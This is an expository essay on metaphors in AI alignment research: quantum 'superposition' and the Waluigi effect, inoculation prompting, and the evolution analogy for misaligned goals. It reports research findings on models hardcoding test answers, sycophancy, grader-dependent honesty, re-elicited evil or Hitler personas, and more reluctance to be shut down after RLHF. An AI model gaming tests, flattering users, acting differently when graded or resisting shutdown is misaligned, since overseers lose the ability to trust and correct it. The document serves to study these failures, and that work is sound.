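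Han and colleagues studied what reward training does to such a representation in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026). They trained several language models to move through mazes made of emoji. They rewarded the models for reaching one emoji, such as a triangular ruler, and punished them for reaching another, such as a card index. A third emoji was neutral. They chose emoji with no obvious good or bad associations and got similar results when they swapped the rewarded and punished ones.

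They then averaged the model's internal states when it made moves that led to reward, and subtracted the average for the other moves. This gave a "reward vector", a direction in the space of internal states. They calculated a "punishment vector" in the same way, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Some of that opposition comes from the subtraction. If the averages for reward, punishment and neutral moves were equally far apart, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite. Subtracting only the neutral average would give +0.5 in that case, but when they tried this, the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

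When Han and colleagues added the punishment vector to a model's internal states during unrelated tasks, the model described itself more negatively, refused more requests, expressed more uncertainty and kept going back over its reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The vectors also worked in models that had never trained on the mazes. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning used a representation the models already had, and they do not claim that the models experience anything.

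This supports Turner's revised view that pretraining supplies concepts for reinforcement learning to build on. It does not show that the models came to seek reward, because a model can represent how well things are going without having reward as its goal. The effects largely persisted when the team replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, so they are not specific to training on reward. Han doesn't think the trained models liked the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although the team did not test this rigorously.

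## Quantum superposition and measurement collapse

In a metaphor borrowed from quantum physics, a language model holds many possible characters in "superposition", and each reply "collapses" them toward one. In textbook quantum physics, a particle can be in a combination of several states, and measuring it leaves it in only one. The metaphor suggests that a model doesn't have the single set of aims we assume when we ask whether it seeks reward. People have also concluded from it that a chatbot has no settled character until it answers, and that one bad answer can fix a bad character for good. Neither conclusion depends on quantum physics, and the second holds only under special assumptions.

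### Simulators, role play and the Waluigi effect

The pseudonymous writer Janus introduced the superposition metaphor to the alignment field in 2022. Janus proposed thinking of a base model as a simulator, which predicts text by imitating whatever might have produced the text so far. The characters it imitates are called "simulacra". A page of dialogue is rarely enough to identify the speaker, so the model has to allow for many possibilities. A later commentary, *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, describes this as "a weighted superposition of many possible generative processes", which results in a probability for each possible next token.

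In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) set out the academic version of the idea. They compare a chatbot to an improvising performer who works out a part along the way, rather than an actor who has studied one. They borrow little from the physics, defining a superposition as "a distribution over all possible simulacra", and they take no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly. They limit their claims to base models.

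Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, took more from physics and drew bolder conclusions. In one example, a prompt describes a character called Bob who hates croissants. Bob may be sincere, or he may secretly love croissants and be pretending. Nardo called the sincere character a "luigi" and the pretender a "waluigi", after a video game hero and his villainous counterpart. Nardo called each character's weight its "amplitude", and conjectured that the superposition of characters will typically collapse to the waluigi and stay there. Nardo concluded that RLHF is "irreparably inadequate" as a solution to alignment.

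The wording has also spread into philosophy. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) asks what it would be like to be a superposition of simulacra. The question depends heavily on taking "superposition" in its quantum sense. If the word means only that the text leaves two characters about equally likely, it doesn't describe anything that is both characters at once.

### A mixture updated by evidence

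The classical account needs only probability theory. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers. The probability of a reply is the average of the probabilities that the different speakers would give it, weighted by how likely each speaker is:

$$P(\text{reply}) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{reply}\mid z)$$

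Here *z* stands for a speaker, and every probability takes the conversation so far as given. Once the reply is part of the text, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$P(z\mid \text{reply}) = \frac{P(z)\,P(\text{reply}\mid z)}{P(\text{reply})}$$

Suppose the prompt makes Bob 80% likely to be sincere. A sincere Bob praises croissants in 5% of his replies, perhaps as a joke, and a pretender does so in 40%. The chance that the next reply praises croissants is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 12%. If it does, the probability that Bob is a pretender rises from 20% to 0.08/0.12, or 67%.

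| | Sincere Bob | Pretender |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 80% | 20% |
| After a reply that praises croissants | 33% | 67% |
| After a reply that criticizes them | 86% | 14% |

Nardo's post describes a roughly Bayesian update in which each weight is multiplied by the likelihood of the text. The "amplitude" is therefore an ordinary probability, and the "collapse" is just this update. A doctor revises the chance of a disease in the same way after reading a test result.

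The metaphor leaves it unclear how the characters combine. Nardo writes at one point that the model averages their logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If two equally weighted characters would say "yes" with probabilities of 90% and 1%, and otherwise say "no", averaging the logits gives about a 23% chance of "yes", while averaging the probabilities gives about 45%. A physicist would add amplitudes, which is a third procedure.

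There is also no single correct list of characters. Nardo pointed out in the comments that the same model can be divided into simulacra in more than one way, and compared this to the "preferred basis problem" in quantum mechanics. A model could equally be described as a mixture of fixed scripts, one for every possible conversation. The 67% figure therefore depends on the analyst's choice to describe the model as two Bobs with those habits.

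How well real models fit the account depends on their training. Kang and colleagues compared seven open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. If a model matches the distribution of human speech, human replies should be about as predictable to it as its own samples. This was nearly true of the base models, but for the tuned models, their own text was very predictable and human text much less so. Kang and colleagues argue that tuning gives a model a single voice that depends little on the conversation, so it is no longer a simple mixture of human speakers. Shanahan and colleagues had warned that reinforcement learning might blur the distinction between simulator and simulacra. The account is therefore least reliable for models that have had alignment training, which are the ones most people use.

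### Two paths to a detector

A quantum state can do things that no mixture can. In a standard experiment, a half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light into two paths, and a second such mirror recombines them in front of two detectors. Each path contributes an amplitude to the first detector. An amplitude has a size, *A*, and a phase, φ, which is an angle. The Born rule says that the probability of an outcome is the square of the size of its total amplitude. For two paths this gives

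$$P = A_1^2 + A_2^2 + 2A_1A_2\cos(\varphi_1-\varphi_2)$$

With equal paths, each amplitude has a size of one half.

| | Sum of the squares | Interference term | Probability at the first detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases equal | 0.25 + 0.25 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Phases opposite | 0.25 + 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of the two paths | 0.25 + 0.25 | None | 0.5 |

If an experimenter blocks one path, a photon reaches the first detector a quarter of the time. If both paths are open and their contributions have opposite phases, the photon never reaches that detector. A mixture of characters can't produce this cancellation, because its probability for any reply lies between the lowest and highest probabilities among its characters. If a sincere Bob and a pretender would each say "yes" half the time, the mixture's probability of "yes" is also one half.

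Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, explains that an ordinary language model has no states whose relative phases affect later outcomes and does not read out its answers by the Born rule. He builds a small quantum version of attention, which combines information from different parts of a text, to show what would have to be added: complex amplitudes, a procedure that preserves their phases, and a quantum measurement at the end. He does not present this version as a description of real models or claim that it would run faster.

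Svozil makes the same point about words with several meanings. In older systems, the vector for "bank" is roughly an average of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each occurs. A modern model starts from one vector for "bank", then computes different vectors for it near "river" and near "loan". Svozil denies that this is a collapse. The computation also involves no chance, so the same sentence gives the same vector every time, while the result of a quantum measurement is generally random.

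A defender of the metaphor could correctly point out that language models contain cancellation, because the numbers inside them can be negative and add up to zero. A network might well give a reply a lower probability than every character on an analyst's list would give it, which would show that the network is not a mixture of those characters. But the numbers still wouldn't be quantum amplitudes, since the model doesn't obtain its probabilities by squaring them. Language models and quantum systems share some of the mathematics of vectors, but this formal analogy does not extend to interference.

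### Answer shares relabeled as squared amplitudes

Some papers apply the quantum notation directly to chatbots. Laine (2025), in *Semantic Wave Functions*, asked a chatbot ten times whether the sky was blue, after telling it that the sun was shining, that it was morning and that it was dark. The chatbot answered "No" three times, "No." six times and "no" once. Laine wrote these shares as squared amplitudes:

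$$|\langle \text{No}\mid\text{prompt}\rangle|^2 = 0.3,\quad |\langle \text{No.}\mid\text{prompt}\rangle|^2 = 0.6,\quad |\langle \text{no}\mid\text{prompt}\rangle|^2 = 0.1$$

The amplitudes therefore have sizes of about 0.55, 0.77 and 0.32. Squaring them gives back the shares, and the data don't constrain the phases. Any three proportions that add up to 1 would fit equally well, including those of three kinds of wine in a cellar.

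The relabeling could lead to a new prediction only if someone measured a combination of the answers. Quantum theory allows a test for an equal combination of "No" with a period and "No" without one. It would come out positive about 87% of the time if the two answers had equal phases and 3% if they had opposite phases, while an ordinary mixture would give 45%. Nobody can perform this test on a chatbot, which only returns one answer or another.

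Laine repeated the question at a lower sampling temperature, and "No." rose to nine answers in ten. This shift toward the most common answer follows from the ordinary sampling rule but not from the labels in the first test. Laine concedes that these are analogies, and that standard models have no complex amplitudes and do not follow the Schrödinger equation. In response, Laine proposes extending the model's vectors to complex values, but adding a phase this way is not evidence that the original model had one.

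Qin (2025), in *Universal language model with the intervention of quantum theory*, relabels word counts instead. The word "vector" appears 40 times in the paper, with three uses that account for 6, 25 and 9 of the occurrences. Qin puts the shares on the diagonal of a density matrix, the table physicists use to describe both mixtures and superpositions:

$$\rho_{\text{vector}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.15 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.625 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.225\end{pmatrix}$$

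Interference between the three uses would appear in the off-diagonal entries, which are all zero here. The matrix is therefore a mixture by quantum theory's own standards. Qin sensibly advises readers not to think of a word as collapsing into one of its meanings.

### Rerunning a conversation

In the textbook account, a measurement changes the particle, and the experimenter cannot go back to the earlier state. No one can copy an unknown quantum state beforehand, either. A conversation with a language model, however, is only text, so anyone who saved it can delete the last reply and sample again from the same probabilities.

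To support their picture, Shanahan and colleagues imagine a game of 20 Questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which it couldn't do if it had settled on one at the start. But getting the same object every time wouldn't show that the chatbot had settled on it, because a model with a strong favorite might keep naming it without having stored it anywhere.

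Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain why a model asked to pick a secret number usually has no number to remember. Its temporary working memory is fully determined by the text and the fixed weights. Chance enters only when the program samples a token, so a random choice that never becomes a token is not stored. The exception is a system that keeps hidden reasoning between turns, where the model can write the number down.

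They studied a game in which one player picks a five-digit number and scores the other's guesses. Their "superposition host" is an ordinary program that never picks a number. For each guess, it randomly draws a number that fits its earlier answers and scores the guess against that number. In 300 simulated games per host, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both this host and one with a fixed number. An ordinary computer can therefore implement superposition in Shanahan and colleagues' sense.

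Actual chatbots do worse than this ideal. In each of five games with ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026, the assistant claimed to have chosen a number and later contradicted itself, so it was not maintaining a set of numbers consistent with everything it had said. The first contradiction came between the fourth and seventh turns. In the simulations, even a host that respected the earlier answers on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games. Shanahan and colleagues' claim that a chatbot's answers will be consistent with all its earlier ones is too strong, at least for this kind of game.

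Researchers now use branching as an experimental tool. *Lying to Win* (2026) plays 20 Questions with a model up to a certain point, then splits the game into "parallel worlds" to test for deception. In a game from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the researchers tell the model to choose secretly among ten options, but their program writes the yes-or-no answers. Two of these answers rule out every option except one, so the possibilities narrow to a single "choice" through answers the model did not give.

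Branching also suits a different quantum metaphor, the multiverse. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes a conversation as one path through a branching multiverse, which a user can rewind without destroying the branches already visited. But these branches come from the many-worlds interpretation, which was devised to do without collapse, so writers who use both "multiverse" and "collapse" are combining rival accounts of quantum mechanics. The multiverse metaphor also fits poorly because a chatbot user can visit other branches by clicking a button, which people in a many-worlds universe cannot do. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that AI specialists chose physics because they know it better than the theory of narrative, and recommends literary work on fictional worlds instead. That work seems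 a better source for stories with several possible continuations, since it creates no false expectation of interference.

### Whether the waluigi is permanent

A user who never goes back might still worry that one bad reply settles which character the model is playing. Nardo argued that it does, because a sincere Bob would never praise croissants, so one word of praise rules him out. Criticism never rules out the pretender, who can say everything a sincere Bob would. Nardo concluded that the waluigi must replace the sincere character if the conversation goes on long enough.

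The asymmetry is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A commenter on the post considered a luigi that always outputs "A" and a waluigi that outputs "A" or "B" with equal probability. If both start at 50%, each "A" doubles the odds in favor of the luigi. After ten, the waluigi's probability is 1 in 1,025. The chance of ever seeing a "B" never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts, because half the time there is no waluigi.

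Other commenters tried to defend the claim by pointing out that a model can read only a limited amount of text. If it can read only the last ten letters, the waluigi's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a "B" will appear eventually. But the same limit lets the model switch back. After a "B", it outputs "A" half the time, and once it has produced ten in a row, it can no longer read the "B" and the luigi is again more likely. In this example the switch in either direction takes about 2,050 letters on average. The waluigi becomes permanent only with a further assumption, which one commenter made, that a waluigi who has said "B" will say nothing else. The wait for a first "B" also roughly doubles with every extra letter the model can read, so the argument has little force for a model that can read a whole book. Nardo accepted that the transitions "aren't inevitable".

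Calling the collapse "permanent" also assumes that a sincere Bob has exactly zero chance of praising croissants. In the earlier example that chance was 5%, and one reply praising croissants raised the probability that Bob was pretending to 67%. A critical reply afterward lowers that probability to 56%, and a second lowers it to 44%, so Bob is again more likely to be sincere. The user can speed this up by writing that Bob was joking.

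As evidence, Nardo cited conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again. People tend to share the conversations that go wrong, so these examples are weak evidence of how often a chatbot recovers. They do fit the mixture account, in which hostile text makes further hostile text more likely.

The argument about RLHF has a similar gap. Nardo reasoned that a pretender who always gives approved answers would survive the training. That is correct, but training doesn't favor either of two motives that earn the same reward, as with the robot and the red goal. Another commenter therefore objected that the approved answers give the pretender no advantage over the sincere character. Nardo's argument shows how RLHF might fail to remove a hidden character, but not how it would strengthen one. Nardo also cited experiments in which models expressed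 more reluctance to be shut down after more RLHF. Those results are concerning whether or not anyone describes the models as superpositions.

### Other uses of "superposition" and "collapse"

Researchers who study the insides of networks use "superposition" for features stored as overlapping directions. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so. The cost is interference of a non-quantum kind. If a state contains feature *u* with strength *a* and feature *v* with strength *b*, reading off the first one gives

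$$u\cdot(au+bv) = a + b\,(u\cdot v)$$

where *u* and *v* have length 1. The second term is an error due to their overlap. Svozil calculates how such errors add up for random directions. With 40 other features active at equal strength in 4,000 dimensions, the typical error is about a tenth of the strength of the feature being read. This superposition concerns many features that are present together, whereas the characters in a mixture are alternatives. It also doesn't collapse when the program samples a token.

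"Mode collapse" is a loss of variety that training can cause by changing a model's weights. It affects every later conversation, and regenerating a reply will not undo it. Sampling also "collapses" the possibilities to one token, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user starts from the full range. A mode-collapsed model could still be uncertain about Bob's character while expressing that uncertainty in the same few phrases.

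"Model collapse" can happen when developers train each new generation of models on text from the previous one. Rare kinds of content tend to disappear first, and errors build up. The remedy is to keep enough human text in the training data. That would not help with a chatbot that has turned hostile in the middle of a conversation, but deleting the hostile reply may be enough.

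## Inoculation as a name for a training method

The character a chatbot plays depends partly on the text it is given. Two research groups used this in a training method they published in October 2025, in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). Both papers showed that a model picks up less of a bad habit from its training data if the training prompts ask for that habit. Daniel Tan suggested the name when the groups discovered that they were testing the same idea.

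The method has three steps:

1. Collect training answers that teach something useful but also show an unwanted trait, such as code that passes a test by hardcoding the expected result.
2. Add an instruction to the prompts that asks for the trait, leave the answers unchanged, and fine-tune the model as usual.
3. Drop the instruction when people use the model.

The experiments support the claim that the trait appears less often when nothing in the prompt resembles the training instruction. This is a weaker claim than the name "inoculation" suggests, which is that the model becomes immune to the trait.

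### The experiments of October 2025

Tan and colleagues' simplest test used school math problems in which every solution was written in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 also answered ordinary chat questions in capitalized Spanish. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model almost never spoke Spanish afterward but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

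As a side effect, the instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capitalization less well, which the researchers could not explain. They report no such loss in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, although its results depended on the test prompt. It gave capitalized English answers 75% of the time when the prompt asked it to be concise and 35% of the time when it did not.

The group also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. An instruction describing the model as malicious and evil greatly reduced this unrelated misbehavior in three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. The models kept the narrow habit, so those trained on insecure code still wrote it. A similar instruction that mentioned coding but no fault did not reduce the unrelated misbehavior.

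Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on four tasks, mostly with small models. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad habit before training and how well it worked as an inoculation.

| Task | Model | Unwanted habit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Mixtral Instruct | Hardcoding the answer to a test | 0.57 |
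| Scoring restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Qwen-2-7B | Harassment | 0.69 |

They also ran the Python task on Qwen-2-7B. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, even though every training answer was a hack. The researchers think it still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions. But the method can be sensitive to wording. On the divisor task, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective.

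### Less pressure to change

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general. Supervised training raises the score of each training token in proportion to 1 minus its current probability, which means a more probable token gets a smaller update. Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The push toward Spanish is proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it.

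To test this, they first taught a model that a character named Alice speaks German and one named Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice." The model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, so the model had not learned to associate Alice with German, it spoke German as Bob too. In another version, where Alice wrote in capitals, the effect was weaker.

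Wichers and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Let *T* be how strongly a model shows a trait:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,\big(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{instructed}}\big)$$

The left side is the change in the trait when the prompt omits the instruction. *T*_data is the trait's level in the training answers, *T*_instructed is the level that the instruction produces before training, and *k* is the share of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the trait starts at 10 out of 100, its level in the training answers is 90, and *k* is 1. Training without the instruction raises the trait to 90. If the instruction produces 70, there are 20 points left to learn, so the trait ends at 30. If the instruction produces 95, training lowers the trait to 5.

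In 32 measurements on GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was usually close to 1 and somewhat lower for large changes. The formula also explains why instructing the model to be playful had the unwanted effect of stopping it from learning empathy, since playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. It doesn't explain the lost capitals and can only describe them as a low *k*, because an instruction to speak Spanish presumably doesn't produce capitals.

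Contrary to the simple account, the instructions protected Qwen-2-7B during training even though none of them had made it hack beforehand. The model may have learned early in the run to connect the instruction with the hacks, but then the protection would come from that connection and not from anything the instruction produced at the start.

### Steering with a "dose" of the trait

Earlier in 2025, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* had compared a related method to a vaccine. Researchers average a model's internal states over answers that show a trait, such as "evil", and subtract the average over answers that show its opposite. The difference is a direction *v*. During training they add it to the internal state *h* at one layer, with strength ε:

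$$\tilde h = h + \varepsilon v$$

In preventative steering, researchers add a persona vector for an unwanted trait during training and stop adding it once training is over. Anthropic described this as "loosely analogous to giving the model a vaccine" and wrote that a dose of "evil" would make evil training data affect the model less. A forum version of *Persona vectors* explains that the researchers supply the change in personality themselves, which relieves the model of the pressure to make it. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* kept "loosely analogous" but put "Vaccinating" in a subheading.

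*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on strongly evil answers gave the model an evil score of about 92 out of 100. Steering held the score to 33 and inoculation prompting to 32, but the two methods do not seem to work in quite the same way. Inoculation prompts nearly removed the push that training exerted along the evil direction, while steering reversed it. The prompts also made the training answers more predictable, but steering could make them less predictable, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that steering merely relieves pressure. When the researchers removed the push along the evil direction altogether, steering still gave some protection and prompting gave as much as before, so changes to that push can't fully explain how either method works.

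### What the vaccine comparison maps

A vaccine exposes the body to a harmless form or fragment of a pathogen. Immune cells that recognize it multiply, and some survive for years, ready to respond when the real pathogen arrives. Inoculation prompting instead trains the model to show the trait in one context, and as a result the model shows it less in others. The model gains no comparable defense, because it doesn't learn to detect hardcoded tests or respond to them.

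| | Vaccination | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Deliberate exposure reduces later harm | Asking for a trait in training makes it rarer later |
| Positive analogy | Most vaccines prevent a disease better than they cure it | The method blocks a new trait better than it removes an old one |
| Negative analogy | The dose is weaker than the disease | The training answers show the trait at full strength |
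| Negative analogy | The body keeps a defense that recognizes the pathogen | The model keeps a link between the trait and a context |
| Candidate inference | Protection lasts through later exposure | ? |

The second row comes from Grant and colleagues, who trained a model that was already strongly evil on more evil answers. Steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, but inoculation with three alternating prompts lowered it by less than 1. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt did somewhat better in a milder case, lowering the score by about 5 points, while steering lowered it by 28.

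The timing also differs, because people get a vaccine before they are exposed to the disease, whereas the instruction has to be present during the harmful training. If a developer later trains the model on similar data without the instruction, the pressure account gives no reason to expect protection. In this respect, the instruction is more like a lead apron during an X-ray, which works only while the patient is wearing it.

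Varying the instruction weakened protection in one of Grant and colleagues' comparisons, whereas medicine suggests that a vaccine against several strains should protect more broadly than a vaccine against one. Training on sycophantic answers produced a score of 94. Single fixed instructions held it to 6 on average, but alternating among three instructions held it only to 41. Further training may not work like extra doses of a vaccine either, because Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two of their tasks that protection weakens as training goes on.

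### Whether the protection lasts

Tan and colleagues reported in their original paper that inoculated models often show the trait when a prompt invites it, whereas immune models would resist. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation instruction, then tested it with other system prompts. Some harmless prompts brought back broad misbehavior. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the prompts alone do not explain the misbehavior.

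In another of their experiments, the training data included answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of tests that used the data's answer format. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never did so without a system prompt, but when the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Instructions of similar form sometimes brought the persona back too, even when they meant the opposite. The effect varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, a much narrower range of instructions brought the persona back.

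Inoculated models tend to behave worst under prompts that resemble the training instruction. The metaphor suggests the opposite, because vaccines tend to work best against strains that resemble the one in the dose.

Internal states similar to those in training predict the return of an inoculated trait better than similar wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction. Across many other prompts, they compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state during inoculated training. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. For a habit of writing in capitals,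 the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These are correlations from one model family, so they don't show that the internal state causes the trait to return.

Training conditions matter too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The training instruction later produced misaligned replies about 22% of the time when another model had written the answers, and about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. In the second case, the related prompts they tried had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the method at an earlier stage of training and found the same weakness. Related cues raised misalignment from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51 on one set of questions.

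Some evidence suggests that inoculation does not always tie a trait to context. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and that some protection remained even with the training instruction present. In Wichers and colleagues' Reddit task, inoculated models that were asked to be mean also wrote less harassing replies. The pressure account can explain these results without appealing to immunity, because training has little to add in any context if the instruction already produces the trait in full. Still, the link to context is common enough that a clean result on a test without the instruction proves little. Testers faced a similar problem with the o3 checkpoint whose honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

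### Wanted traits become conditional too

Inoculation prompting can weaken traits that the prompt does not mention, whereas a measles vaccine should not affect a child's ability to learn French. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated and extended seven earlier setups. They argue that a model can tie everything it learns to any fixed pattern in its training prompts. In one setup, they trained a model on playful answers in French, with an instruction asking for playfulness. The model then showed less of both traits when the instruction was removed.

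In several setups, even irrelevant training prompts, such as a statement that honey never spoils, suppressed some traits. This suggests that part of the method's apparent success comes from testing the model with a different prompt than it was trained with. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation instruction, the wanted trait usually recovered, but the unwanted one often returned too.

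Their work offers a likely explanation for the lost capitals. When they repeated the Spanish and capitals experiment, a fixed instruction meant to suppress one trait suppressed both, and rewording the instruction restored much of the wanted trait. But irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait in that setup, so fixed wording can't be the whole cause.

Grant and colleagues found that random and neutral prompts gave almost no protection, leaving 95% to 97% of the evil score intact. The disagreement comes partly from the tests, because more of the trait disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Riché and Warncke themselves say that when the method works well, most of the benefit is genuine inoculation.

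### Methods built in response

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) addresses both problems with stratified inoculation prompting. The researchers select a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted trait, and pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted one. All other examples get the inoculation instruction. The clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training run. In six setups, with models of 7 to 70 billion weights, the models showed less of the unwanted trait on unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation and, on average, kept more of the wanted one.

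Developers have to choose the clean examples carefully, because letting contaminated answers into the clean set substantially increased leakage. Inoculating clean answers by mistake did little harm. The model still showed the unwanted trait when explicitly asked for it.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train this adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Afterwards they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The method works even for traits that no instruction can produce. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the model didn't know. Ordinary inoculation failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, but with an inoculation adapter it learned some French without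 reliably learning the cipher.

The basic version of the adapter also left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than the prompt method did. Variants that preserved more of the wanted trait generally lost some of these advantages. The results across the nine setups are too uncertain to show how much adapters improve on the best alternatives.

The newest revision replaces the English instruction with one that users cannot type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) teach a frozen model a new token that stands for the trait, use it as the training instruction, and delete it before release. On extreme-sports advice, a Qwen model trained with stratified inoculation gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when prompted with the English instruction, compared with 0.1% for one trained with their method. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and attackers with access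 to the weights recovered part of the trait in two of three models.

Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the trait behind an input users can't reach rather than deleting it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* uses the word "quarantine" for its own special token, and that word describes the method better than "inoculation" does, because a quarantined disease still exists and can escape.

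### The case for the name

The name conveys the method's most surprising feature, that asking for a fault during training can make it rarer afterward. A reader who hears "inoculation" will at least expect the training to reduce the fault. The metaphor did not lead to the original discovery, because both groups were already running experiments when Tan proposed the name.

The name also passes McDermott's test. If someone replaced "inoculation" with G0034, the formula and the experiments would support the same conclusions, since nothing in them refers to an immune system. Researchers have also changed their explanations of the method without having to defend the metaphor. In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project wrote that the original theory was that matching the instructions to the behavior that training rewards would keep the model from learning to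 disobey. The commenter now thinks the method works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a bad persona.

The method is useful in practice. Riché and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training, and Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6. Tan and colleagues have since toned down their subtitle, from a 2025 version in which the method "can suppress" traits to the conference version of *Inoculation Prompting*, in which it "can reduce trait expression". The newer wording gives developers a reason to test a model under many different prompts before release, which someone expecting immunity might not think to do.

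## Evolution and selective breeding as models of training

Another metaphor from biology, older than "inoculation", compares training to evolution and is used to argue about whether training can reliably give a model the aims its developers want. Natural selection favored human ancestors who left more descendants, yet many people today use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, take this as a reason to expect training to produce unintended aims. Most of their critics accept that humans don't pursue reproduction above all else, but doubt that we can infer much about gradient descent from this.

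### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, either directly or by helping relatives.
2. The resulting humans want other things, such as food, sex, friendship and art. When they became able to have sex without having children, many did.
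3. Gradient descent also changes a system until it does well by an outside criterion, without specifying what the system should want.
4. A model trained this way may therefore want something other than what its training rewarded, and this may become obvious only when the model gets new options.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) calls human evolution "the only case we know about" of an optimization process producing general intelligence. He argues that the world corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that matches the training criterion in every tested case and differs from it elsewhere. He therefore expects a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good aims do.

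Soares made evolution the "central analogy" of *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Apes ate because they were hungry, and they could not reason about their genes. Their human descendants can, but they still don't eat for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing those genes on. Soares expects a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which its abilities leap forward and its alignment fails to keep up.

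Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". AI Frontiers' summary of the book describes evolution as its cautionary tale for anyone who hopes to get friendly AI by selecting friendly responses. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used food as his example. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but new technology brought foods like Oreos and turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

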